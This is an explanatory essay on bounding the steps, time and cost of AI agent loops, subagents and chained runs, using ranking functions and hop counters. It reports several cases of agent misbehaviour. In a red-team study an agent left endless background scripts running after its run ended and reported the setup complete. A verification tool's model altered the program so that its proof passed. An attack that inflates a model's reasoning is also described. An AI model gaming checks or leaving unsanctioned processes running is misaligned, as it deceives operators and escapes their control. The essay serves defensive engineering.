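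$$(F', T') < (F, T) \iff F' < F \;\text{ or }\; (F' = F \text{ and } T' < T)$$

| What happens in the step | Pair before | Pair after | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail and tries remain | (40, 3) | (40, 2) | Tries |
| The tests fail on the last try | (40, 1) | (39, 3) | Files |
| The tests pass at once | (40, 3) | (39, 3) | Files |

The order is well-founded, so the run ends. The number of files can fall at most 40 times. If the run never ended, the number of tries would have to keep falling forever after the last of those falls, but a whole number can't fall below zero.

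To get a limit on the number of steps, we turn the pair into a single number that also falls each time:

$$g(F, T) = 3(F - 1) + T$$

with $g = 0$ when no files are left. A failed try with others remaining lowers $T$, and therefore $g$, by one. When the scaffold moves on to the next file, the new value is $3(F-2) + 3 = 3(F-1)$, which is lower than the old one by $T$, and $T$ is at least one. At the start, $g = 3 \times 39 + 3 = 120$, so the run takes at most 120 steps. Turing did the same in 1949. He gave a version of his measure as a single whole number, in which he multiplied the outer loop's counter by $2^{80}$ and the inner loop's by $2^{40}$, so that a fall in the outer counter outweighed any rise in the inner one.

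The limit of 120 holds however good or bad the tests are. Even if the scaffold simply accepted the model's claim that a file was finished, a false claim would still remove the file from the list and bring the run closer to its end. The tests are there to check that the work is correct.

The proof fails if the model's output can add files to the list. An agent that updates one file may well find another that needs the same change, and if the scaffold accepts every addition, $F$ can rise without bound. If the scaffold accepts at most ten additions in the whole run, the agent can work on at most 50 files, and the limit becomes 150 steps.

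The lexicographic order proves that the run ends even if the next file gets a million tries, because any fall in the number of files left outweighs any rise in the number of tries. We get the limit of 120 only because the scaffold always resets the tries to three. If the model's output set the number of tries for each file, the run would still end, but we couldn't calculate a limit in advance.

### A budget that the model's output sets

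The simplest case of this kind is a program that first asks the model "How many steps do you need?" and then takes that many steps. Once the scaffold has read the reply $n$, the number of steps left is an ordinary ranking function. But no whole number is large enough for the state before the reply. If we gave that state the value $k$, the model might reply $k + 1$, and the value would then have to fall more than $k$ times, which it can't do without going below zero.

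The solution is a value greater than every whole number, the first infinite ordinal, written $\omega$. The whole numbers with $\omega$ on top are still well-founded, because a descent from $\omega$ must land on some whole number $n$, and at most $n$ further falls can follow. Every run therefore ends, but no fixed number of steps bounds all runs. If the scaffold asked the question a second time after the first batch of steps, the proof would start from $\omega \cdot 2$, which is two copies of the whole numbers, one after the other.

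*A Cook's Tour of Countable Nondeterminism* (Apt and Plotkin, 1981) analyses a small programming language in which one step can have infinitely many outcomes, as many as there are whole numbers. It shows that whole numbers are then not enough for proofs of total correctness, which show that a program ends and gives the right result. These proofs have to use countable ordinals. Reading $n$ from a model's reply of unlimited length is a random assignment, the usual name for an instruction that gives a variable an arbitrary value. The term appears in the title of the later full paper, Apt and Plotkin's *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment*.

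König's lemma shows why the number of steps no longer has a limit here. All possible runs form a tree, with the starting state at the root and a branch for each possible outcome of a step. The lemma guarantees a longest path only if every path is finite and every point has finitely many branches. When the reply sets the budget, the root has one branch for every whole number, and the branch for $n$ continues for $n$ steps. Every path is still finite, but there are paths of every length, so none is the longest.

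One line restores the limit:

```
n = min(read_number(reply), 100)
```

The root now has at most 101 branches, one for each value of $n$ from 0 to 100, and no run takes more than 100 steps after the opening reply. Capping only the reply's length would also bound the run, but the bound would be too large to be useful. With $n$ capped, a low estimate from the model shortens the run and a high one can't take it past 100 steps, though the operator still has to authorise all 100.

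If the scaffold grants up to 100 more steps whenever the model's output contains a request for them, the run may never end, because the number of extensions is unlimited. If the run starts with 100 steps and allows at most two extensions, the pair (extensions left, steps left) keeps decreasing in lexicographic order, and the run stops within 300 steps.

### Free steps, resets and refills

Every proof so far fails if any path through the scaffold leaves the measure unchanged, or raises it without lowering something more important.

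A free step is one that uses up none of the loop's budget. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, one kind of free step is enough to allow an endless run, because the model may produce the output that causes it every time. The uncounted retry after an unreadable output is one example. The fuel in Fang and colleagues' lemma could allow another, because their token budget covers only output tokens and an empty output with no tool call might use none. The lemma excludes this case by assumption. A scaffold that counts only steps with tool calls, as Anthropic's setting does, is safe as long as a step without a tool call ends the run. If a developer adds a check that rejects a premature closing message and sends the agent back to work, closing messages become free steps, and the agent could send them forever without using up a turn.

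Resets are harder to spot because they often look sensible. Suppose a scaffold stops the agent after ten steps without progress, and sets the count back to zero whenever the model's output reports progress. A model that reports progress at every ninth step, truthfully or not, keeps the run going forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues determine progress from the evidence their gate produces, and ignore the worker's own account. If the evidence last changed at attempt $j^*$ and the scaffold allows $w$ attempts without a change, the run ends after at most

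$$\min\{m,\; w + j^*\}$$

attempts. The maximum $m$ is still necessary. An agent that makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again changes the evidence every time, and without $m$ it could go on forever.

Resetting a counter is safe when a higher-priority quantity falls at the same time, as with the tries for each file. A scaffold could allow ten steps at the start, record the lowest number of failing tests so far, and allow ten more steps only when the agent lowers that record. Tests that break again later don't raise the record. If the agent can't alter the tests and starts with five failures, the record can fall at most five times, and the run takes at most $10 + 5 \times 10 = 60$ steps.

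A crash can also reset a counter, since a count held in memory returns to zero when the program restarts. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by keeping a permanent record of each run, and their program reads from it how many times the run has sent finished work back for repair. When they removed this feature to check that their tests protected it, the test ran without ever finishing or reporting a failure.

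A credit balance can also refill automatically. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex to revive a project after a software fault had erased his chats. The agent began reviewing the same data over and over on a computer he could reach only remotely, and he didn't check it while travelling in Europe with a poor connection. He had never limited how often the service could buy another $5 of credit, so OpenAI charged him $5 again and again, on some days more than 20 times. The total came to just under $500, and he got no refund.

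Each $5 of credit was fuel, since the agent's calls used it up. But an empty balance triggered a new purchase, with no limit on the number of purchases, so no ranking function could be built on the balance. Albergotti recommends limiting automatic top-ups, which also repairs the proof. With at most ten top-ups, the pair (top-ups left, credit left) decreases lexicographically, and the run can buy no more than $50 of extra credit. A daily limit would not be enough, because a cap of $20 a day bounds the cost of each day but not the number of days the run can continue.

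### Gas and fuel in other programs

Ethereum is a public network that runs programs called smart contracts. Strangers write these contracts, and many computers run the same ones, so the network needs a way to stop a contract that might never end. It charges a unit called gas for each instruction. Whoever starts a contract sets a gas limit and pays for the gas used. If the gas runs out, the network stops the contract, undoes its changes and keeps the fee.

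Gas also helps with proofs about unknown code. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) covers contracts that call other contracts, which may call back into the first one before it has finished. Because every computation has a finite amount of gas, the paper can prove termination and reason by well-founded induction. The prover assumes that a property holds for all executions with less gas and shows that it also holds for the current one. The unknown contract has the same role as the model in an agent loop, and the proof assumes only that the contract uses up gas.

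*Preventing Out-of-Gas Exceptions by Typing* (2024) says that proving a contract terminates is not trivial even with gas, because a prover has to show that every instruction that lets the contract continue uses some. It mentions the first machine-checked termination proof for Ethereum's low-level code, which makes minimal assumptions about how much gas each operation uses. The paper itself aims to ensure before a contract runs that it won't run out of gas, using rules that a checker applies to the program text. Those rules forbid functions that call themselves, so this guarantee may greatly restrict what a programmer can write.

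Ethereum determines the gas charge for each instruction before running it, so it can refuse an instruction that the remaining gas doesn't cover. An agent's scaffold can measure the fuel a model call uses only after the output is finished, so it can exceed its limit unless it reserves enough fuel beforehand for the longest output it allows.

Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, use fuel for another reason. Lean and Rocq, two widely used ones, normally accept a recursive function only with a proof that it ends. A researcher may want to define an interpreter for a language whose programs can run forever, and no such proof exists. The usual way out is to add a whole number as an extra input. In Lean, the core of an agent loop would look like this:

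```
def run : Nat → State → Result
  | 0,        _ => .outOfFuel
  | fuel + 1, s =>
      match step s with
      | .finished r => .done r
      | .more s'    => run fuel s'
```

Lean accepts this definition because the number passed to the inner call of `run` is always one smaller, whatever `step` returns. `step` could therefore stand for a model call followed by a tool call, but it must itself always return, which is the same condition Bhardwaj and colleagues set. The result `outOfFuel` is distinct from `done`, so a proof about finished runs can't accidentally include runs that ran out of fuel. `outOfFuel` leaves open whether the program would have ended with more fuel.

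### Ranking functions that a model proposes

The ranking function for a loop with a counter is easy to write. Other loops need more ingenuity, and researchers now use language models to propose ranking functions for them. A separate checker then determines whether each proposed function is valid.

Li and colleagues built such a system, RAINFALL, for C programs. One of their examples starts with two arbitrary whole numbers, $x$ and $y$. While $x$ is positive, the loop subtracts $y$ from $x$, then adds one to $y$. From $x = 1$ and $y = -3$, $x$ rises before it falls, going 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1, −3. Li and colleagues show that no single linear formula in $x$ and $y$ is a ranking function for this loop, but a lexicographic pair works. The first part of the pair is $1 - y$ while $y$ is zero or negative, and 0 after that. The second part is $x$. The first part falls on each pass until it reaches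 0, and from then on $x$ falls.

RAINFALL gives the model the program with four marked places for code that records the proposed measure and asserts that it falls. The model sometimes changed the program itself as well. In the example, it might replace "subtract $y$" with "subtract 1", and $x$ would then be a valid ranking function, but only for the changed program. RAINFALL therefore compares the structure of the returned program with the original, checks that the assertions cover everything a ranking function requires, and passes the result to a conventional verifier. If a check fails, the model gets the reason, such as a starting state from which the measure doesn't fall, and tries again.

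RAINFALL, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs that do end. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of a 2026 verification competition, proved 22 fewer, and the two tools together proved 346. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* uses the same division of labour to find a maximum number of passes through the loop, which is more useful to an operator than knowing only that the loop ends. In its system, LIFT, the model proposes the number and a formal checker accepts or refutes it. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 test programs end.

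These tools could help a reviewer who receives a scaffold without an obvious counter. The test programs in Li and colleagues' example read their starting values from a function that the verifier treats as able to return any integer. A reviewer could replace the model call with such a function, so that the verifier would work under the arbitrary-output assumption. The reviewer would first have to reduce the scaffold to a small C program with one loop. Li and colleagues also ignore integer overflow. RAINFALL itself runs a loop around a language model, and that loop stops because the user sets a budget of queries and time. If the budget runs out before RAINFALL reaches an answer, it returns "Unknown".

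## Adding up the limits of nested loops, repairs and subagents

Most agent systems put loops inside other loops. Suppose an agent may work for up to 20 steps, after which an evaluator (a test suite or a second model) judges the result. If the evaluator rejects the work, the agent gets another round, up to five rounds in all. Model calls sometimes fail because the service is overloaded, so the scaffold tries each call up to three times:

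```
for round in range(5):
    for step in range(20):
        for attempt in range(3):
            ...
```

The worst case is $5 \times 20 \times 3 = 300$ model calls. Each limit looks small on its own, and if the three are set in different files, perhaps nobody has multiplied them.

Limits multiply when the inner counter resets on every pass of the outer loop. The limits of loops that run one after the other add, so up to 20 steps of drafting followed by up to 20 steps of checking make at most 40. If the step counter in the example carried over from round to round, all five rounds would share 20 steps and the run would make at most 60 calls.

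Layers left out of the count also multiply the total. If the library that sends the calls tries each one three times before reporting a failure, the 300 calls become 900. If the evaluator is a model, its calls add to that.

The run must end, because the triple (rounds left, steps left, attempts left) keeps decreasing in lexicographic order. To cap model calls below the product of the three loop limits, a developer can count calls in the one function that sends them all and refuse the 101st. The loop limits can still end the run sooner, but they can't take it past 100 calls.

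### Task graphs without repair

Some scaffolds divide a job into tasks and record which tasks need the results of others. These dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from earlier tasks to later ones and no path leads back to its start. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes such a scaffold, Graph Harness, but includes no implementation or experiments.

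A graph doesn't limit retries by itself. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and saw runaway recovery loops in three of the four that used graphs. Wei saw none in the seven built as state machines, which have a fixed list of states and permitted transitions. Wei calls this judgement subjective, and four projects is a very small sample.

In Graph Harness, each task $v$ therefore has a timeout $\tau_v$ and a retry budget $b_v$. The scaffold makes one first attempt and at most $b_v$ retries, and each attempt lasts at most $\tau_v$. The tasks together run for at most

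$$\sum_{v} \tau_v\,(b_v + 1)$$

plus a further timeout for every task that waits for a person's approval. The proof has three parts:

1. The graph has no cycles, so as long as some task is unfinished, there is an unfinished task whose predecessors have all finished.
2. Every attempt ends by its timeout, and the number of attempts per task is finite.
3. A finished task never reopens.

The first part doesn't cover what happens when a task needs all its predecessors to succeed and one of them fails for good. The task can't start, and in Wei's table of permitted transitions a pending task can only become ready. The scaffold has to cancel the task, or the scaffold may wait for it forever.

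Wei's example is a bug fix with ten tasks: two searches, two file reads, an analysis, two alternative patches, a documentation update, a test run and a report. If each attempt times out after five minutes and each task allows two retries, running the tasks one at a time takes at most $10 \times 5 \times 3 = 150$ minutes. If the scaffold instead starts each task as soon as it can, the limit falls to 90 minutes, because the longest chain has six tasks (search, read, analyse, patch, test, report). Running tasks in parallel doesn't lower the limit on model calls, since all ten tasks can still use all three attempts.

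The formula covers one fixed graph. When retries and small changes to a task's settings have both failed, Wei lets the scaffold request a new plan, which is a new graph with new budgets. The rules fix the order of these recovery actions, but limiting the whole run also requires a maximum number of plans and a maximum size for each. With at most three plans of ten such tasks each, the limit rises from 150 minutes to 450.

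### Sending finished work back

Mistakes in earlier work often cause failures late in a job. If the tests keep failing because the design was wrong, more attempts to pass them won't help. Wei doesn't allow going back to finished tasks, because the proof holds only if they stay finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow it and calculate how much extra work it adds.

In this system, each task $v$ is a loop with at most $m_v$ attempts. If a task uses them all without passing its check, the scaffold may go back to one of its ancestors, meaning a task whose results it depends on, directly or through other tasks. The scaffold first runs every other task that can still run. It then reopens the ancestor and everything downstream of it, and restores the attempts of all the reopened tasks. A single counter limits the whole run to $R$ of these repairs.

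The number of attempts left is not a ranking function, because a repair raises it. Bhardwaj and colleagues put the number of repairs left in front of it. Let $\rho$ be the number of repairs so far and $k_v$ the number of attempts that task $v$ has used since its counter was last restored. The measure is the pair

$$\Phi = \Big(R - \rho,\ \sum_v (m_v - k_v)\Big)$$

in lexicographic order. An attempt lowers the second number and leaves the first alone. A repair may raise the second number, but it lowers the first. Starting a task changes neither, but the scaffold can start each task only once between two repairs, so these steps can't go on forever. The run therefore ends, provided every single attempt does and no task waits for a person.

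To get a limit on the number of attempts, we look at the $R + 1$ stretches into which $R$ repairs divide the run. In each stretch a task makes at most $m_v$ attempts, so the total is at most

$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

For four tasks with five attempts each and $R = 2$, this gives $3 \times 20 = 60$. A run can reach this limit. Suppose the tasks form a chain A, B, C, D, and in each of the three stretches the first three tasks pass on their fifth attempt and D fails five times. The scaffold goes back to A after the first two stretches and halts after the third, when the run has made 60 attempts.

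If an attempt is an agent loop of 20 steps with up to three tries per call, those 60 attempts allow 3,600 model calls.

The formula often gives a higher limit than necessary. If D can send work back only to C, each repair reopens two tasks instead of four, and the limit falls to $20 + 10 + 10 = 40$. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser formula because an operator can calculate it without tracing which tasks depend on which. They also cap the $R$ that a configuration may set, since each additional repair adds the whole sum again.

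### Whether the repair budget has to be global

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the proof depends on a single repair counter for the whole run. With separate counters, in their example, a task P that repairs Q and a task Q that repairs P could keep repairing each other endlessly, as described earlier.

The paper's definition lets a repair go back only to an ancestor, so P and Q cannot each send repairs back to the other. They would have to be each other's ancestors, and the graph would then contain a cycle.

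An endless run is still possible with a shared ancestor. Suppose P and Q both depend on A, and each may send work back to A once. A repair uses up the credit of the task whose failure caused it. It also reopens A, P and Q, and the scaffold restores the counters of the other reopened tasks, including their repair credit. If P and Q take turns to fail, this happens:

| Pass | Task that fails | Credit of P and Q before the repair | Credit of P and Q after it |
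|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | Q | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | P | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | Q | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Pass 4 starts and ends with the same credit as pass 2, so the run can go on forever without any task exceeding its limit. This could realistically happen, because A produces a slightly different result each time, and a version that suits P may not suit Q. If the scaffold also restored the credit of the task that failed, P could keep the run going without Q.

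Now suppose the scaffold never restores repair credit. Every repair uses up one credit and nothing puts it back, so the run contains at most as many repairs as there were credits at the start. If task $v$ starts with $R_v$ credits, the earlier proof works with the sum of the remaining credits in place of $R - \rho$, and the number of attempts is at most

$$\Big(1 + \sum_v R_v\Big)\sum_v m_v$$

With five attempts each for A, P and Q, and one credit each for P and Q, the limit is $3 \times 15 = 45$. A separate counter for each task is therefore enough, as long as nothing resets it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim holds only for counters that a repair resets, as their system does with the attempts of each reopened task.

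A single counter is still usually better, because separate credits add up. In a graph where 40 tasks may each cause one repair, the run could contain 40 repairs and 41 times the basic number of attempts. With one counter and $R = 2$, the limit is three times the basic number, however many tasks there are.

### Agents that start other agents

Many scaffolds give an agent a tool that starts another agent, often called a subagent, to handle part of the work. If each agent gets its own 20 steps, the total number of steps depends on how many agents there can be.

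Suppose an agent can start one subagent at each step, and the scaffold allows three levels. The top agent takes 20 steps and starts 20 children. They take 400 steps between them and start 400 grandchildren, which take 8,000 steps. The total is

$$20 + 20^2 + 20^3 = 8{,}420$$

A fourth level would raise it to 168,420. Many models can also request several tool calls in one output. If each step can start five subagents, three levels allow 202,020 steps. Calculating any such limit requires a cap on children per step as well as a cap on depth.

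Without a limit on depth, the total number of steps has no bound. The top agent can start a child in its first step, the child can start a grandchild in its first step, and so on. If each parent waits for its child's answer, no agent ever takes a second step, so none reaches its limit of 20 and the run never ends.

If all the agents in a run share a pool of 100 steps, and the scaffold refuses model calls once the pool is empty, the run takes at most 100 steps. This limit holds however deeply the agents are nested and however many children each one starts.

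Parents can also divide their budget. An agent with 60 steps left that gives 25 to a child keeps 35, and if the child returns the steps it didn't use, the total is still correct. Dividing is safe because the sum over all agents falls by one at every step. Copying is not. If an agent with $n$ steps left takes one step, starts a child with $n - 1$ steps and keeps $n - 1$ for itself, the maximum number of steps $T(n)$ is

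$$T(n) = 1 + 2\,T(n-1) = 2^n - 1$$

because the parent and the child can both go on to do the same.

| How a child gets its steps | Depth limit | Most steps in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fresh steps for every agent | Three levels | 8,420 |
| 20 fresh steps for every agent | None | No limit |
| A copy of what the parent has left, starting from 20 | None | 1,048,575 |
| A share of what the parent has left, starting from 100 | None | 100 |
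| One pool of 100 steps for all agents | None | 100 |

Developers can easily copy the counter by mistake, as in the third row, because many programming languages copy a number when passing it to a function. A developer who passes `steps_left` to a child agent may believe that the two agents share it.

One subagent can use up a shared pool before the others start, and the top agent may have no steps left to combine the results. A scaffold can reserve ten of the 100 steps for the top agent. If subagents run at the same time, the pool must also check and subtract in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two subagents could both read that one step is left and both take it.

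### A measure for a growing set of agents

The proof for fresh budgets with a depth limit needs a new kind of ranking function because the total number of steps left can increase. The total is 20 at the start, but if the first step starts a child, the parent has 19 steps left and the child has 20, so the total rises to 39.

The multiset order solves this. A multiset is a collection that can contain the same item more than once. A multiset becomes smaller when we take out an item and put in any finite number of smaller items, or none. For example, {3} is larger than {2, 2, 2, 2}, even though it has fewer items, and {2, 2, 2, 2} is larger than {2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1}.

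The order on multisets is well-founded if the order on their items is. Suppose a multiset could keep getting smaller forever. We draw each removed item as the parent of the items that replace it. Each item is removed at most once, so an endless sequence needs infinitely many items. The multiset starts with finitely many items, and each has finitely many children, so by König's lemma the drawing contains an endless path. The items along that path get smaller forever, which is impossible because the order on items is well-founded.

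For subagents, each item in the multiset pairs the number of levels still allowed below an agent with the number of steps that agent has left. The top agent starts at (2, 20). When it takes a step and starts a child, the scaffold replaces its pair with (2, 19) for the parent and (1, 20) for the child. Both are smaller than (2, 20) in lexicographic order, so the multiset gets smaller. Without a depth limit, each item is only the number of steps left, so {20} becomes {19, 20}, which is not smaller because it still contains a 20.

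The proof doesn't depend on a child getting 20 steps. A child could get a million, or a number from the model's output, and the run would still end, because the child has one level fewer than its parent. But the limit of 8,420 steps would no longer hold, and if the model's output sets the budget, we can't state any limit in advance. If each child instead gets a copy of its parent's remaining budget, {20} turns into {19, 19}, so the run ends even without a depth limit, after up to about a million steps.

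The same reasoning applies to tasks that split into further tasks. Wei excludes them from Graph Harness because the number of tasks would have no limit, and suggests allowing them later with a bounded depth. By the multiset order, a bounded depth is enough for the run to end, provided each task ends and splits into finitely many others. Calculating a limit on the total number of tasks again requires one more cap, on how many tasks each one can split into. If ten tasks can each split into at most five, and those into at most five again, there are at most $10 + 50 + 250 = 310$ tasks.

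### Runs that start other runs

All these limits apply within one run. They don't help when the end of one run leads to another, because each new run gets a fresh budget. This can happen through a schedule, an event such as a changed file, or a message from another agent.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, can start an agent's turn on a schedule or in response to a message. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and access to a computer. By default, a "heartbeat" starts a turn every 30 minutes with a checklist of things to look after, which the agent can edit. That is 48 turns a day, so if each turn could take 20 steps, an agent could take 960 steps a day indefinitely. In the study, scheduled turns often failed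 to start.

The researchers tried four times to draw the agents into loops. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, ran on the model Kimi K2.5. In one test, a researcher who owned neither agent told each to answer the other's posts with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when Shapira and colleagues wrote their report. Without being asked, the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other.

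The result is real but easy to exaggerate. The researcher set up the exchange on purpose, and it used 60,000 tokens in nine days, or less than 7,000 a day, which costs very little. An earlier apparent loop alarmed the owner into shutting down an agent, but it turned out that a user had kept the conversation going by sending a message every few turns. In another test, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes, and the exchange ended by itself after about six minutes. When asked to keep checking for changed files until nothing changed, an agent stopped after about three minutes.

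Even so, a step limit on each run would not have stopped the nine-day exchange if every incoming message started a new run. Each run would answer one message and end properly, so someone checking the runs one at a time would see nothing wrong.

In another of the four tests, Ash was asked to monitor a file. It started two background scripts that looped forever and reported that the setup was complete. The scripts kept running after the agent's run ended. No step limit covers such scripts, so a scaffold that counts steps also has to end the programs a run leaves behind, or at least set a limit on them.

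### Hop counters

A limit on a chain of runs has to pass from each run to the next. The internet has used this method for decades. Computers called routers pass each packet of data towards its destination, and if their information about routes disagrees, a packet can travel in circles. RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol* (1981), the standard that defines these packets, gives each packet a number called its time to live. The sender sets the number, each point on the route that processes the packet lowers it, and the network destroys the packet if the number reaches zero before the packet arrives.

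The standard measures the time to live in seconds, but each router must subtract at least one, however fast it is. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)*, which reproduces part of RFC 1812, a later standard for routers, therefore calls it "effectively a hop count limit", where a hop is one stage of the journey from router to router. The field has eight bits, so its value is at most 255, and no packet can pass through more than 255 routers. Fuel works because each step must use up a fixed minimum, which here is one.

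Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a hop counter for Lambda, a service that runs a customer's function whenever a specified event occurs. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* gives the example of a function that writes a message to a queue, which triggers the same function again. Each event carries a count in its metadata, and the software that sends the next event increases that count. After about 16 invocations in one chain, Lambda stops the next one and notifies the customer. The check is on by default, and AWS (2026) announced in August that it now covers all commercial regions.

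An agent scaffold can do the same with messages. A message written by a person has a count of zero, and any message a run sends has a count one higher than the message that started the run. With a limit of 16, the exchange between Ash and Flux would have ended within 16 replies. The scaffold has to write the count itself, outside the text of the message, because the limit would depend on the model again if the model had to copy the number into its output.

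A run that reads several messages with different counts should take the highest. Lambda does this when a function receives a batch of messages from a queue. According to AWS, it drops the whole batch if the highest count exceeds 16, including any harmless messages. Taking only the count of whatever started the run would be unsafe. In the nine-day exchange, Flux set up a scheduled job to look for new messages from Ash. Because the clock starts such a run, its count and the count of its replies would begin at zero unless the scaffold also checked the messages the run had read.

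The count also has to be passed on at every step of the loop. Lambda can follow a chain through its own functions and four other AWS services, but AWS can't detect a loop that passes through any other service, such as the database DynamoDB. The function must also use a recent enough version of AWS's software, and customers can turn the check off for functions that call themselves on purpose. Gaps are more common with agents, because one agent can write to a file, web page or email that another later reads, and few of these will carry a count.

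Error handling can also create a loop. After Lambda has stopped a chain, the event may go to a separate queue for failed messages. AWS warns that if that queue starts the same function, the customer has built a second loop. Lambda stops this one too, unless the customer has turned off the check.

A hop counter limits the length of a chain, but not the number of runs in it. It is a copied budget, because two messages from the same run each carry their own count. If every run sends two messages and each starts another run, 16 levels contain $2^{16} - 1 = 65{,}535$ runs. To limit the total, the scaffold also has to limit how many messages a run may send. If each run takes at most $s$ steps and sends at most $k$ messages that start runs, and a chain has at most $h$ runs, then one message from outside leads to at most

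$$s\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{h-1})$$

steps. With $s = 20$, $k = 1$ and $h = 16$, that is 320. With $k = 2$, it is more than 1.3 million. A shared pool for everything that follows from one outside message works here too, but the scaffold then has to keep the pool somewhere that all the runs can reach.

Schedules need their own limit because they otherwise keep starting new runs. The scaffold can give each schedule, including those that agents create, an expiry date or a maximum number of runs. Some services, such as an agent that answers a company's email, are meant to run indefinitely. An operator can't state a maximum for their total work, but can still state one for the work that a single incoming email may cause.

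## Limiting the time and cost of each step

The proofs for single loops, repairs and subagents all assume that every model call, tool call and check returns. The scaffold has to ensure this separately by limiting each kind of call. These limits also determine how far a run can exceed its budget.

### Making every call return

A language model generates its output in a loop, adding one token at a time until it produces a special token that ends the output. Under the arbitrary-output assumption that token may never come, so this loop needs a step budget too. Developers set one by sending a maximum number of output tokens with each request. The model service counts the tokens, so nothing in the output can change the maximum. The service cuts off any output that reaches the maximum, perhaps in the middle of a tool call, and the scaffold should count that output as a step, like any other unreadable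 output.

The cap also has to cover the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. SC Media describes an attack that the security company Forcepoint has written about. The attacker adds a sentence to an ordinary question, asking the model to first doubt its own reasoning from every angle, and the model produces far more reasoning than the question needs. A generous cap has little downside in normal use. For example, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, only the tokens a model actually produces count towards the limit on output per minute. But the operator has to budget for the full cap, because any call may reach it.

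A cap on tokens doesn't limit time, since a server can stall halfway through an answer. Many network libraries offer a timeout that restarts whenever data arrives. If a service sends one token every 20 seconds, a 30-second timeout of this kind never fires, and an output of 8,000 tokens takes more than 44 hours. The scaffold therefore also needs a deadline for the whole call.

Retries extend a deadline in the same way. Three 60-second tries with 10-second pauses between them take up to 200 seconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention Temporal, a platform for long-running programs, which has a setting that limits a task's total time across all its retries.

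Tools and checks need deadlines too. Even a check that only runs a test suite needs one, because the tests run code the agent wrote, and that code may loop forever.

A person who has to approve an action may never answer, so each approval request needs an expiry time. The scaffold should treat an expired request as a refusal, since otherwise an agent could get any action approved by asking when nobody is available. Waiting time also needs a separate clock, because waiting through a colleague's lunch break would usually use up a 30-minute limit. If the scaffold stops the work clock during each wait and allows at most three approval requests that each expire after eight hours, a run with a 30-minute limit on work ends within 24 and a half hours.

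The scaffold can also save its state, end the process and start again when the answer arrives. It then has to restore the number of steps taken and the money spent along with the conversation, or every approval will reset the budget.

### What a timeout stops

When a deadline passes, the scaffold can stop waiting for the work, request its cancellation, or kill it. Developers call all three "timeouts", but their effects differ.

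| What the scaffold does | Program on the same computer | Call to a remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Stops waiting | The program keeps running | The service may keep working and charge for it |
| Asks the work to cancel | The program can save its work and exit, or ignore the request | The service may stop, if it supports cancellation |
| Kills the work | The operating system ends the program, but programs it started may survive | Only the service can do this |

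Suppose an agent runs a test suite that takes ten minutes, and the scaffold stops waiting after one minute without killing the process. The scaffold reports a timeout to the model, and the model requests the tests again. After ten such steps, the scaffold's log shows ten steps of one minute each, but ten copies of the suite are running at once. They compete for the same processor, so each takes longer than ten minutes, and they may overwrite each other's files.

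To stop the work itself, the scaffold can use all three actions in turn:

```
job = start_in_own_group(command)
if not job.finished_within(60):
    job.ask_group_to_stop()
    job.finished_within(5)
    job.kill_group()
```

The scaffold first asks the program to exit because killing it halfway through writing a file can leave the file damaged. A program can ignore the request, so the scaffold kills it five seconds later, and the step can last about 65 seconds instead of 60. The scaffold kills the whole process group because a shell command often starts other programs, which would keep running if only the shell were killed. A program can still leave its group, so a more reliable method is to run each tool in a container, an isolated environment that the scaffold can delete with everything in it. That would also remove background scripts like those Ash left running.

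With a remote call, the scaffold can only close the connection or send a cancellation request. If it gives up on a long model output after 60 seconds and sends the same request again, the service may finish both and charge for both. The token count normally arrives with the reply, so a scaffold that adds up costs from replies records nothing for the abandoned call. It should charge the run for the most that call could have cost.

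Charges can also continue after work really has stopped. OpenAI has charged for eligible container sessions by the minute since June, with a five-minute minimum (*Changelog*, 2026). If an agent opens a new container in each of 30 steps and uses it for 20 seconds, it uses ten minutes in total, but the operator pays for 150. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported a $200 rise in charges over 20 minutes after deleting every access key. The report is unverified, and the rise may only reflect a delay in showing earlier usage.

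### How far a run can exceed its budget

Suppose the scaffold checks a budget $B$ only between steps, and no step costs more than $c$. It starts a step only if the spending so far, $S$, is below $B$. After the step, the total is at most

$$S + c < B + c$$

so the overshoot is less than the cost of one step. If $p$ calls can run at the same time, each may pass the check before the others have reported their cost, and the bound becomes

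$$B + p\,c$$

With a budget of $5, steps of up to $2 and ten parallel calls, a run can cost almost $25. If a tool starts a subagent and waits for it, $c$ includes everything the subagent spends, so the largest step can cost more than it appears to.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found this fault in their own system, in a loop with a 120-second limit. The program checked the elapsed time only before each attempt, and one attempt ran for more than 300 seconds. An unrelated 300-second default elsewhere in the program stopped it.

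Most of the overshoot disappears if the scaffold turns the remaining budget into a cap on the next call. Let $R = B - S$ be the money left, $n$ the number of input tokens in the next request, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token. The largest output the run can afford is

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{R - q_{\text{in}}\,n}{q_{\text{out}}} \right\rfloor$$

tokens. Take prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With 50 cents left and a conversation of 100,000 tokens, reading costs 20 cents, and the other 30 cents pay for 30,000 output tokens. With 21 cents left, the run could afford only 1,000, which may be too few for a useful answer. The scaffold should therefore end the run once $m$ falls below a set minimum.

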